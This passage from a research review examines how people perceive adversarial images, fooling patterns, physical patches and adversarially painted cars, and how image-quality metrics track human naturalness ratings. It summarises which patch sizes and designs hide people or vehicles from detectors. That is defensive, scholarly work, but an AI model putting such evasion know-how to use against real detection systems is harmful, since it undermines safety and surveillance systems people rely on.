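| Noise towards the wrong class in the question | Noise towards a different wrong class | Which looks more like one class or the other, in alternating blocks? | 389 | 5 to 7 |

The noise changed colour values by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. The researchers computed it using six networks, randomly rotating, resizing and shifting the picture as they did so, so that the noise would work on different screens and at different viewing distances. Each participant judged 96 pairs, plus eight with an obvious answer to check attention. The researchers asked participants to rely on their own perception and told them their answers would be compared with a machine's.

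People favoured the same version as the networks in all three experiments and for every class tested. The bias grew with the strength of the noise, but was already statistically significant at a strength of 2 levels in each experiment.

The experiments are more convincing together than separately. Noise that makes a picture of a cat look more cat-like to a network might just sharpen the picture, and people may prefer sharper pictures. Mirrored noise is equally strong but may be harder to see, so people could have picked whichever version looked more distorted. In a follow-up test, the unmirrored noise did look more distorted, but this did not explain people's choices.

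Neither explanation works for the pairs with two wrong classes. People gave different answers about the same two pictures depending on which class the question named, and a general preference for sharp or distorted pictures could not produce that. The experiment's weakness is its strange question, since people may interpret "more cat-like" differently when looking at an omelette.

### How small the bias is

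In the experiment with two wrong classes, people chose the version the noise favoured 52% of the time at 2 levels. A network that the researchers did not use to compute the noise did so 85.3% of the time. If the noise determined some choices and the rest were guesses, it determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

This bias is far too weak to notice in one person's behaviour. In a forced choice between two pictures, 52% corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.07. A single participant would have to judge about 4,900 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing the bias at the usual 5% significance threshold. The study could measure it because 389 people each made roughly 24 choices at this noise strength, more than 9,000 in total.

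A reliable 52% shows that the difference between the versions affects perception for at least some pictures, although viewers may be unable to say what the difference is. Even noise of 2 levels is therefore not "imperceptible" in the strictest sense, that no difference can be detected. It can still be imperceptible in weaker senses, and people made relatively few mistakes when classifying single pictures with noise of 16 levels.

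However, this test compares two noisy versions of a picture, rather than a noisy version with the original. Because both contain noise, they can differ by up to 4 levels when the budget is 2. In the experiment by Sen's group, the median participant noticed noise on the panda at about 4 levels.

The noise was also unusual because it had to fool several networks from many viewing angles. Noise fitted to a single network may influence people less. Even with the multi-network noise, the pictures that most affected another network were only slightly more likely to have a large effect on people, with rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.29.

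Noise that follows the outlines in a picture seems to influence people more. Veerabadran and colleagues compared noise from convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture, with noise from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of it. At a noise strength of 16 levels, 396 people had to choose which of the two versions looked like the target class, and they more often chose the one from the self-attention networks. This noise contained more edges, and people's preference for a picture was weakly correlated with the strength of its edges (0.16). Some of what looks like random noise may therefore be a subtle change to the shapes in the picture.

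### Patterns that look meaningless to people

Other experiments test whether people can work out a model's wrong answer from images that have been visibly altered. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) used five published sets of images. Two sets contained "fooling images", which are abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as objects. AlexNet, for instance, labelled a golden blob a "bagel". The other sets contained handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with misleading textures.

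Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 online participants for most experiments and 400 for one. In all but one experiment, participants learned that a machine had given adversarial images surprising labels, and had to guess those labels. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who matched the machine's labels more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and calculated the average share of images on which participants matched the machine's label.

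| Task | Expected from guessing | Average agreement | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns: machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| Fooling patterns: machine's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Fooling patterns: guess the machine's answer from 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Fooling patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
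| Static: find the picture that matches a label among eight | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Altered digits: choose among the nine other digits | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| Patch of noise in a photograph: machine's label or a random one | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| Textured objects: machine's label or a random one | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

The last two columns can give very different impressions of the same answers. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the machine once on average. The original analysis counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that blindfolded participants would score 45% on this measure. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched the machine on even half of the pictures.

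Agreement was still about five times chance, so people did see something in the patterns that related to the labels. The dispute is mostly about what they saw. Dujmović and colleagues found that a few patterns look like the labelled object, such as one that resembles a chain-link fence. Others share a colour or a curve with the object, which helps people rule out labels that don't fit. For 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was no better than chance.

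Their own experiments varied the labels and the pictures. People chose among four labels for each of ten of the fooling patterns. When the three alternatives were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the researchers picked alternatives that shared a visible feature with the pattern, that rate fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For example, one pattern was a glowing orange curve that the network labeled a volcano, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

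Agreement also depended on which image was used. For each label, a separate group selected the most and least convincing of five fooling patterns. People agreed with the network more often than chance on the most convincing patterns and less often than chance on the least convincing, although the network was equally confident about both. Dujmović and colleagues then generated new static images and asked people which of three matched a given label. Agreement was at chance overall, and no image did significantly better. When the alternatives were chosen to compete, agreement was below chance even for patterns that fooled at least nine of ten networks.

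The competing labels made agreement harder by design, just as random labels made it easier, so no single percentage describes how well people understand a model's mistakes. But the network gave its own labels more than 99% confidence with 999 alternatives available, including the lighter and the table lamp. The features that were enough for the network to choose a label only narrowed the choice for people, and Dujmović and colleagues make a good case that this difference is large.

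Zhou and Firestone make a more modest claim than their title suggests. They doubt that people could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even in a forced choice. They also distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, and they suggest that people saw the fooling patterns this way.

The two groups also disagree about why people cannot read faint noise. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the reason may be the limits of the eye rather than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail on changes that anyone can see, such as a shift in colour or an object in an unusual pose. People see these changes but do not use them to decide what the object is.

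### Noise from robust models

Perturbations can have a much larger effect on people if the attacker computes them on an adversarially trained model. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, made such perturbations with several versions of ResNet-50. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no masking patterns, then chose among nine animal classes, such as dog, bird and crab.

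The largest perturbations in the main tests had an L2 norm of 30. When these were generated with the robust model to move an image away from its class, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When they were generated to move the image toward a particular new class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% from guessing. Perturbations of the same size from the standard model had almost no effect. Blending in a real picture of the target class, within the same limit, did not work either. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on a very short glimpse.

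Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations small because random noise of the same size does not change what people see and different photographs are usually much further apart. But the perturbations are larger than those in most attacks. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 30 in their 224-by-224-pixel images is a typical change of about 20 levels out of 255. That norm is slightly larger than the 27 for the recoloured wall. A budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of at most about 12.

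If most people see a bird in an altered picture of a dog, a model that answers "bird" is no longer making a mistake. An attacker who strengthens noise until it fools a robust model may therefore also change what people see, so that the model's answer is no longer an error. This is less likely with noise from standard models. That noise did not shift people's answers here, which is compatible with the 52% that Veerabadran's group found, because a bias of two percentage points would be hard to detect when people can see the whole animal and have nine options.

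Robust models do not necessarily sort pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used a generative model to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed. For example, one might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels without a time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

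Each of the four classifiers predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Much of this result follows from the design, because the two classifiers in each pair always gave opposite answers. Whenever a person agreed with one, they disagreed with the other, so the average across all four had to be 50%. The experiment does show that none of the four matched people's choices noticeably better than the others. The majority answer of other people predicted an individual's choice at least 85% of the time, so the pictures were clear enough for people to largely agree on them.

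A fairer comparison used 17 robust models that were not involved in creating the pictures. Their classifications matched participants' answers 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The changes that affect a robust model's classification are therefore often meaningful to people, but the model and the viewer can still place the boundary between two classes differently.

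### Large changes that leave the model's answer alone

A model can also go on giving the original answer after a picture has become unrecognisable. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, a paper by Borji from July 2026, searches for pictures that satisfy

D(x, x′) > ε and f(x′) = y,

where y is the correct label of the original picture x. The usual limit is reversed, so the change must be larger than ε and the model's answer must stay the same. At each step, the search adjusts the picture to keep the model confident in the original label. If this brings the picture too close to the original, the search pushes it away again.

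The paper tested people only in a pilot study, with five participants and 260 judgements. Participants saw tiny pictures from CIFAR-10 and could choose one of the ten classes or answer "cannot tell". The table compares their accuracy on the altered pictures and on pictures with random noise of the same size. The model classified every altered picture correctly.

| Size of the change (L2) | Judgements of altered pictures | People correct, altered pictures | People correct, random noise |
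|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original pictures) | 40 | 85% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 17 | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 19 | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 19 | 37% | 44% |
| 12 | 23 | 9% | 8% |
| 16 | 12 | 8% | 5% |

The gap between people and the model at larger perturbations is too wide to be due to chance, even with a small sample. At an L2 norm of 16, a typical colour value changes by about 74 levels, and people answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The sample is too small to show whether these pictures are easier or harder to recognise than pictures with random noise.

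For that question, the paper relies mainly on a second network as a substitute for people. At the largest size, this network recognised 48.5% of the altered pictures and 14.5% of those with random noise. The five participants did not show this clear difference, and they recognised far fewer of the altered pictures than the network did. The tests on larger photographs from ImageNet involved no people.

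Adversarial training did not help. A model trained this way classified 45% of pictures correctly under ordinary noise attacks, but it still gave the original label to every picture with the largest changes.

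## Human ratings of adversarial patches and painted objects

Physical attacks, such as printed patches and painted vehicles, must work across different distances, angles and lighting, because the attacker usually can't edit the image that reaches the model. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff-NAT* that imperceptible noise is hard to use in the real world because it isn't visible enough. Designers therefore accept that people will see the pattern, and try to make it look as if it belongs there.

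A patch also has to be fairly large. Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, made patches that stop a detector from finding people. They measured the detector's average precision (AP), which combines how many people it finds with how many of its detections are correct, so a lower AP means a stronger attack. A patch covering 5% of the box around a person left the AP at 95%, while one covering 20% reduced it to 17%. On an adult, the larger patch is about 30 by 40 centimetres, according to the paper's supplement.

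Patches can be much harder to see if the attacker edits the image directly. In *IAP*'s study of digital patches, viewers picked out the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary noise patch. This doesn't show that a printed version would remain hidden or still fool a model.

### The Physical Attack Naturalness benchmark

Li and colleagues built the Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) benchmark to measure how natural such attacks look on cars. They rendered the images in CARLA, a driving simulator, with seven versions of the car's surface: one plain, one with a harmless painting, and five with attacks. Three of the attacks (UPC, AdvCam and DAS) disguise their pattern as a picture, such as a cat or a smiling face, while CAMOU and MeshAdv do not.

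Each of the seven versions appeared at a crossroads and in a car park, by day and by night, at distances of 5, 8 and 10 metres, and from 32 combinations of camera angles. This gives 7 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 32 = 2,688 images.

The researchers recruited 126 people on a university campus, and each rated 320 images. Participants viewed each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) on a dark screen. The table shows the average ratings beside the attacked model's accuracy, which comes from the supplement by Li and colleagues.

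| Surface of the car | Average rating | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.93 | 77.3% |
| Harmless painting | 2.85 | 66.8% |
| MeshAdv | 2.77 | 38.3% |
| UPC | 2.48 | 41.7% |
| AdvCam | 2.44 | 40.8% |
| DAS | 2.30 | 35.9% |
| CAMOU | 2.13 | 41.7% |

MeshAdv looked the most natural of the five attacks and CAMOU the least. Li and colleagues conclude that even the best attack remains far less natural than a plain car. But the harmless painting alone lowered the rating by 1.08 points, and MeshAdv scored just 0.08 points below the harmlessly painted car. Most of the gap between MeshAdv and the plain car may therefore reflect how people rate any decorated car, rather than the attack itself.

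The instructions probably contributed to this. The researchers told participants to consider whether the picture was "natural and beautiful in physical world setting", but did not ask them whether the pattern looked suspicious. A low rating could therefore mean that someone found the car ugly, even if they did not suspect an attack.

Participants also disagreed a lot. Li and colleagues excluded three people who gave the same score to over 80% of the images, then removed the ratings that agreed least with the others. The last round of removals raised the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between images, from 0.22 to 0.34. Removing the ratings that disagree most raises this figure by design. Still, every image kept at least ten ratings, and if 0.22 describes a single rating, the average of ten would have a reliability of about 0.74, which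 is good enough to compare groups of hundreds of images.

### Setting, pictures and gaze

Changing the setting improved the naturalness ratings of the same attack by up to 35%. Ratings were higher in bright light and at greater distances, but did not differ significantly between the crossroads and the car park. Camera angle also affected ratings, but it is unclear which views looked most natural, because the main paper and the supplement disagree. The main paper lists eight pitch angles and four yaw angles, while the supplement lists them the other way round and doesn't include the 0° pitch at which the main paper reports higher ratings.

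Settings also affected some attacks more than others. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural from 10 metres away and at some angles. Researchers who use only one view could therefore make their own attack look better, even if they test every attack from it. To prevent this, Li and colleagues recommend a standard set of ten views.

The choice of picture had a smaller effect. Replacing the usual pictures with a cat, the most natural option, improved the ratings of UPC, AdvCam and DAS by 5% to 8%, or up to about 0.2 points. How natural a picture looks by itself is a poor guide to how natural it will look on an object. In a follow-up study, 14 people chose which of two pictures would look more natural on a car, and another 14 judged the pictures without the car. The first group preferred the cat, the dog and the cartoon character Pikachu, while the second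 preferred the flower, the bird and the cat.

Images received lower ratings when people's gaze was more concentrated or fell more on the car. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could make a pattern look more natural by directing people's gaze elsewhere. The correlation could also arise because people stare at cars that look odd, in which case redirecting their gaze would not make the pattern look more natural. DAS is designed to avoid human attention, but people looked at it much as they looked at the other attacks.

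### A network that predicts the ratings

Collecting ratings is slow, so Li and colleagues trained a network, Dual Prior Alignment (DPA), to predict them from the image alone. A standard ResNet-50 first turns the image x into a list of features f(x). DPA also learns one list of features, z₁ to z₅, for each of the five ratings. These serve as typical examples of what people call "bad", "poor" and so on. The network compares the image with each one and calculates the probability of rating k as

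p_k = exp(cos(f(x), z_k)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(x), zⱼ)),

where cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. The predicted score is the average of the five ratings, weighted by these probabilities. For example, if an image matches the "poor" list perfectly (cosine 1) and is unrelated to the others (cosine 0), the probability of a 2 is about 40% and that of each other rating about 15%. The predicted score is then about 2.7.

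The first alignment term makes these probabilities resemble the spread of human ratings. If r_k is the share of people who gave rating k, the term is

L_R = Σ p_k log(p_k / r_k),

which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Li and colleagues added it because participants said in interviews that they were sometimes torn between two ratings. Unlike the average rating, this term also reflects how much people disagree.

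The second term makes the network rely on the areas where people looked. Other networks often based their predictions on irrelevant details in the background. DPA calculates a map A of how strongly each part of the image affects the rating probabilities, and compares it with a map S of where people looked:

L_A = ‖A − S‖².

Training minimises L_S + 8L_R + 3L_A, where L_S is the squared error of the predicted score.

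The table shows the rank correlation between human ratings and the predictions of several methods. HyperIQA is a network that scores an image's quality without comparing it to an original. In the second column, each method's network was trained earlier on other pictures. PSNR and SSIM are formulas, so they need no training.

| Method | Without PAN training | Trained on PAN | Attack absent from training | Photographs of a toy car |
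|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| HyperIQA | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Plain ResNet-50 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| DPA | — | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

Li and colleagues report that DPA beats the best existing method by 64%, but that method is SSIM, which was not trained on the PAN ratings. HyperIQA did almost as well as DPA after training on the same data, so most of the improvement comes from the human ratings rather than the new design. Adding only the gaze term to the plain network raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.71, adding only the rating term raised it to 0.72, and adding both raised it to 0.75.

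The researchers tested DPA on attacks absent from training. They left out each of the seven surfaces in turn, trained on the other six, and combined the predictions for the surfaces left out. The correlation fell to 0.55 in this test and to 0.43 on 504 photographs of a toy car with printed patterns. DPA remained the best method in both tests, but SSIM did almost as well. A correlation of about 0.5 may help screen designs, but it is too weak to replace human ratings of a new attack.

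### How patch papers measure naturalness

Some recent papers use software to judge whether a patch looks natural. In *MAGIC* (2024), language-model agents design patches, and one agent scores each patch for naturalness and accepts it if the score is above a fixed threshold. *MVPatch* (2023) introduces its own automated naturalness score. Such scores make it easy to compare many patches, but they are evidence about human perception only if someone has checked them against human ratings.

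Yan and colleagues asked people to rate patches made by their attack, Diff-NAT. The attack uses a diffusion model to generate a patch from the prompt "A high quality image of a dog". To hide people from a detector, it then alternates between adjusting the word "dog", which may gradually turn the animal into something else, and adjusting the random noise from which the picture develops.

Forty-five participants each chose the four patches they found most natural from a set of 16, six made by Diff-NAT and ten by earlier methods. Random choices would have given each patch about 11 votes (25%). The best Diff-NAT patch received 34 votes (75.6%). The other five ranked among the top nine with 12 to 17 votes each, about the same as three of the older patches. The headline figure of 75.6% therefore reflects one unusually successful patch more than the method as a whole.

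The vote also doesn't show how natural any patch looked in absolute terms. Participants had to choose four even if they disliked them all, and the set included no real photograph or patch of pure noise for comparison. Participants appear to have judged the patches in isolation rather than on clothing, and the follow-up study with cars suggests that seeing pictures on an object can change which ones people prefer.

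Other studies included unaltered objects. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), 32 people rated real traffic signs and signs altered by three attacks, one of which imitates natural damage. The paper reports that the signs with imitation damage were rated close to real ones. Its significance test found differences somewhere among the four kinds of sign, but it was not designed to show that any two kinds were rated equivalently.

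### Recognisable pictures and noise-like patterns

Hu's 2021 study directly compared recognisable pictures with noise-like patterns. The researchers used BigGAN, a network that generates photographs of a chosen class, to make patches that resemble dogs. Twenty-four people saw three such patches and 12 older ones, and voted for every patch that looked natural. Only two of them voted for a noise-like patch shown in the paper, whereas 16 and 18 voted for two of the dog patches. In a second survey, with 24 other people and real pictures for comparison, all 24 voted for a photograph of a dog and 15 for a generated patch. (The survey of earlier papers by Li and colleagues appears to list this study only as a ranking of patches, so it overlooked the comparison with real pictures.)

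The advantage was much smaller when people saw the patterns on clothes. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, a different research group (Hu et al., 2023) asked 93 people to rate pictures of the same T-shirt with eight different patterns. The table compares their results with those of the other two studies.

| Study and scale | Patterns without a picture | Patterns with a picture | Harmless comparison |
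|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues (2021), share of votes | 8% | 67% and 75% | 100%, in a separate survey |
| Hu and colleagues (2023), from 1 to 7 | 1.69 to 2.05 | 2.54 | 5.05 and 6.08 |
| Li and colleagues, from 1 to 5 | 2.13 and 2.77 | 2.30 to 2.48 | 2.85 and 3.93 |

On the T-shirt, the patch based on the 2021 method scored 0.5 to 0.9 points higher than the noise-like patterns, but far below ordinary fabric. The researchers repeated the patches across the clothes when testing attack strength. If they also did so in the rated pictures, the repetition may have made the dog look stranger. On the cars in PAN, the attacks with a picture ranked between the two attacks without a picture, so including a picture gave no consistent advantage.

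The adversarial T-shirt rated most natural had a pattern called AdvCaT, which consists of irregular coloured shapes like those of military camouflage. It scored 4.89, close to the 5.05 for ordinary camouflage and nearly twice the score of the patch with a picture of a dog. People are used to seeing camouflage on clothes, so suiting the object may matter more than showing something recognisable. But participants saw only one image of each T-shirt, so a different camouflage pattern or a different dog could have changed the size of the gap.

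### Naturalness and attack strength

Many patch designers report that a more natural appearance weakens the attack. Hu's 2021 paper explains that detectors learn from many real photographs to ignore natural variations, so a patch that looks like a real photograph resembles something the detector has learned to ignore. The researchers made five patches with different limits on how far the generator's input could move from its typical values, and ten people ranked them by how natural they looked. The less natural the patch looked, the better it hid people from the detector.

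*CNCA* (2024), a paper on vehicle camouflage, calls this trade-off inevitable, but its results are less clear. *CNCA* varied a similar limit and had people rank the five resulting textures. In the table, 5 is the most natural rank.

| Limit | Average rank | Detector's AP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.79 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 3.54 | 45% |
| 1 | 3.33 | 48% |
| 1.5 | 1.46 | 48% |
| None | 1.71 | 52% |

Relaxing the limit from 0.1 to 0.5 made the attack stronger and the texture less natural, as expected. Relaxing it further made the textures look worse but weakened the attack, perhaps because a strong attack is harder to find without the limit. Uglier patterns are therefore not always more effective.

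Different designs can also avoid the trade-off between naturalness and attack strength. AdvCaT looked far more natural than the other adversarial T-shirts, but hid people from a detector in 99% of cases under the paper's usual criterion, compared with 72% for the strongest of the others. Li and colleagues improved DAS by adding DPA's predicted rating to the attack's objective. Eleven people rated the result 19% more natural than the original, and the attack became slightly stronger.

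Yan and colleagues claim that Diff-NAT achieves both goals because it can search many kinds of picture instead of only dogs. It was stronger than earlier natural-looking patches in most of their tests, but they did not compare it with a noise-like patch. Hu's 2021 paper tested one on the same photographs. Against the detector YOLOv2, the noise-like patch reduced AP to 2.1%, while Diff-NAT's patch for that detector reduced it to 4.4%. The same noise-like patch was also stronger than this Diff-NAT patch against five other detectors. The two papers' set-ups may differ slightly, although they report the same AP for another older patch on five of the six detectors.

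## How automated measures compare with human ratings

Human studies are slow and expensive, so a program that predicted people's ratings would be very useful. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of one SCOOTER experiment at about £215 in payments to participants. Automated measures agreed closely with people's ratings in a study of adversarial noise but poorly in SCOOTER's study of semantic edits. However, the two studies differ in many ways besides the kind of change.

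### What SSIM, LPIPS and TOPIQ calculate

SSIM compares two images through a small window that moves across both. In each position of the window it equals

[(2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)] × [(2c + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)].

Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the original and the altered image inside the window, and σ and σ′ are the standard deviations. The covariance c is high if both images get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants C₁ (about 6.5) and C₂ (about 58.5) keep the formula stable in dark or plain areas. The final score is the average over all window positions.

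SSIM accounts for the way texture hides noise. If an attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of 4 levels to a plain grey wall, the average brightness stays the same, σ and c are zero, and SSIM falls to 58.5 / (16 + 58.5), or about 0.79. If the attacker adds the same noise to gravel whose brightness already has a standard deviation of 40 levels, SSIM is about 0.995. But programs usually calculate SSIM from brightness alone. If an attacker turns a cream wall green without changing the brightness of any pixel, SSIM stays at 1, its value for identical images.

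The original version of LPIPS, with the learned weights that Laidlaw's group left out, calculates

d(x, x′) = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p ‖w_l ⊙ (φ_l,p(x) − φ_l,p(x′))‖².

The vector φ_l,p(x) holds the network's responses to image x in layer l at position p, rescaled to a length of 1, and N_l is the number of positions in that layer. The weights w_l come from an experiment in which people saw two distorted versions of a picture and chose the one closer to the original. LPIPS can detect a change in colour or texture that SSIM misses, if the network responds to it.

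TOPIQ also uses a trained network, but the network's coarse layers, which represent the objects in the picture, determine which finer details matter most. TOPIQ then compares those details in the two versions, so a distorted face can count for more than an equally distorted patch of grass. A final step, which the designers trained to match human ratings, converts the comparison into a quality score.

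These measures may not transfer to adversarial images. Fezza and colleagues point out that engineers designed most quality metrics for distortions that occur in particular applications, such as blur and blockiness from compression.

### Noise rated beside the original

Fezza and colleagues built a set of 360 adversarial images to find out which metrics work for them. They cropped twelve ImageNet photographs to 299 by 299 pixels and altered each with six noise attacks at five strengths, chosen to cover the whole scale from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". The attacks, all computed on the Inception V3 classifier, were FGSM, BIM, PGD, MIM, C&W and DeepFool, which looks for a small change that moves the image into another class.

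Eighteen people, aged 21 to 54, graded the images, which were shown beside their originals, in three sessions of up to 20 minutes. The average grades covered the scale fairly evenly, though more were near the top because DeepFool's changes were often invisible. The researchers compared these averages with fifteen full-reference metrics and three norms, and fitted a curve to convert each measure into a predicted grade. The table shows some of the results, including the typical error of the predicted grades on the five-point scale.

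| Measure | Rank correlation with people | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.28 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.36 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.53 |
| VSI | 0.955 | 0.63 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.42 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.61 |
| L∞ | 0.645 | 1.12 |

The best metric was MAD ("most apparent distortion"), which combines two calculations. It uses contrast sensitivity and masking to estimate whether people can see faint distortions, and it measures how much obvious distortions change the picture's appearance. The combination suits a set of images that ranges from invisible noise to severe damage.

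Fezza and colleagues conclude that the norms are unsuitable for measuring visible noise. Their results support this for L∞, but L2 had a higher rank correlation than SSIM and most of the other metrics. L2's rank correlation was identical to PSNR's because PSNR is calculated from the average squared change, so both must put images of equal size in the same order. PSNR had a smaller error only because its logarithmic scale suited the fitted curve better.

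L2's good result is compatible with the failure of norms in the experiment by Sen's group, which deliberately compared patterns of very different shapes, such as a square and a single colour channel. The attacks in Fezza's study all produce noise, and each had five levels of strength, so any measure of the total amount of noise should follow people's grades fairly well.

### Semantic edits rated alone

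Fazlija and colleagues made a similar comparison for the semantic edits in SCOOTER. For each attack, they correlated the average realness rating of each altered picture with its scores on fifteen full-reference metrics. In the table, a positive correlation means that the metric agrees with the human ratings. The second column gives the standard deviation of the TOPIQ scores, which shows how much the pictures from each attack varied on that metric.

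| Attack | Spread of TOPIQ scores | TOPIQ's correlation | Best metric | Worst metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform hue shift | 0.104 | 0.459 | TOPIQ | SSIM, 0.071 |
| DiffAttack | 0.056 | 0.267 | TOPIQ | CW-SSIM, 0.005 |
| ACA | 0.025 | 0.135 | TOPIQ | CW-SSIM, 0.039 |
| Natural Color Fool | 0.040 | 0.127 | PSNR, 0.149 | WaDIQaM, 0.029 |
| AdvPP | 0.046 | 0.097 | TOPIQ | CW-SSIM, −0.156 |
| cAdv | 0.026 | −0.057 | PieAPP, 0.169 | VIF, −0.087 |

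TOPIQ did best overall of the fifteen metrics, but its correlation with human ratings exceeded 0.3 for only one attack. Even these figures are slightly inflated, because the best of fifteen metrics ranks first partly by chance. For AdvPP, the correlation of 0.097 across 241 images is too small to distinguish from zero.

Several metrics appear in both studies, so the choice of metrics does not explain the difference from Fezza's results. SSIM's correlation with human ratings was 0.939 for noise and 0.071 for the hue shift, probably partly because SSIM is insensitive to colour. MAD, the best metric for noise, was not the best for any of the semantic attacks, so its correlation for those attacks was always below 0.46.

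Besides testing different kinds of changes, the studies differ in how much the images varied, whether people saw the originals, and how many people rated each picture. Each of these differences could lower the correlations in SCOOTER, so the results don't establish that metrics work for noise and fail for semantic edits.

### A narrow range of changes

Automated measures usually correlate better with human ratings when the images differ widely in how degraded they look. Almost any sensible metric rates severe noise as worse than invisible noise, but it is harder to rank two images that look nearly equally bad.

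Fezza's figures allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. If a metric's predicted grades have a standard deviation of s, and its errors have a standard deviation of e, the correlation with people's grades is about

s / √(s² + e²).

The grades in that study had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points. If the predicted grades were instead spread evenly over one point of the scale (s = 0.29) and the errors stayed the same, MAD's correlation would fall to about 0.72 and SSIM's to about 0.57. If the predictions covered only half a point, the correlations would be about 0.46 and 0.33. The metrics would be just as accurate, but their correlations would be much closer to those in SCOOTER.

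SCOOTER used one group of settings for each attack and did not deliberately vary the strength. The hue shift is a partial exception because its limit on saturation rises with every failed trial, so some pictures changed far more than others. The hue shift also had the widest spread of TOPIQ scores and the highest correlation, and DiffAttack came second on both. Across all six attacks, the rank correlation between the spread of scores and the reported correlation is 0.6. This is weak evidence because there are so few attacks, but it is what we would expect if a narrow range of scores had lowered the correlations.

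### Ratings without the original

Full-reference metrics measure how much a picture differs from its original, while SCOOTER's participants judged whether a picture looked real. A perfect measure of visible difference would therefore give the green wall a poor score even if people thought the picture was a real photograph.

The original's appearance also affects the ratings. A photograph with yellowish indoor lighting may look modified before anyone edits it. People will then give the altered version a low rating too, but this doesn't affect a full-reference metric, which measures only the difference between the two images. Researchers could reduce the problem by subtracting each original's rating from that of its altered version, though this would need many more ratings per picture.

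Correlations between metrics and human ratings can be well above zero even when raters don't see the original image. In the study of painted cars by Li's group, people rated single images, and SSIM had a rank correlation of 0.46 with their ratings. Those images ranged from plain cars to garish ones, which again made it easier for a metric to match the ratings.

In the study by Laidlaw's group, LPIPS correlated highly with people's answers, even though the attacks included recolouring and warps. This also suggests that the kind of edit alone does not explain why automated measures and human ratings disagree. Under favourable conditions, an automated measure can therefore track people's responses to semantic edits, at least on average.

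### Too few ratings per picture

Many of SCOOTER's images had only two or three ratings, so their averages depend partly on how strict the raters were. No metric can predict that strictness, which limits how well even a perfect metric could correlate with the averages.

The reliability of an average is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between pictures. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

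R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

and a metric that perfectly predicted how real each picture looks to people in general would have a correlation of only about √R with the measured averages.

For Natural Color Fool, 61 people rated 50 altered pictures each. These 3,050 ratings covered 1,839 different pictures, an average of about 1.7 each. If r is 0.2, close to the 0.22 in the study of painted cars, then R is 1.7 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.30, and the highest possible correlation is √0.30, or 0.55. The table repeats this calculation for all six attacks. Its last column divides TOPIQ's correlation by the maximum for each attack, to estimate what the correlation would have been if the average ratings were perfectly reliable.

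| Attack | Ratings per picture | Highest possible correlation | TOPIQ's correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 1.7 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| ACA | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | 0.68 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Uniform hue shift | 8.8 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The correction matters most for the attacks with the fewest ratings, but none of the corrected correlations is close to Fezza's figures. A lower reliability would make little difference. If r were 0.1, the highest corrected correlation would be about 0.65, for the hue shift.

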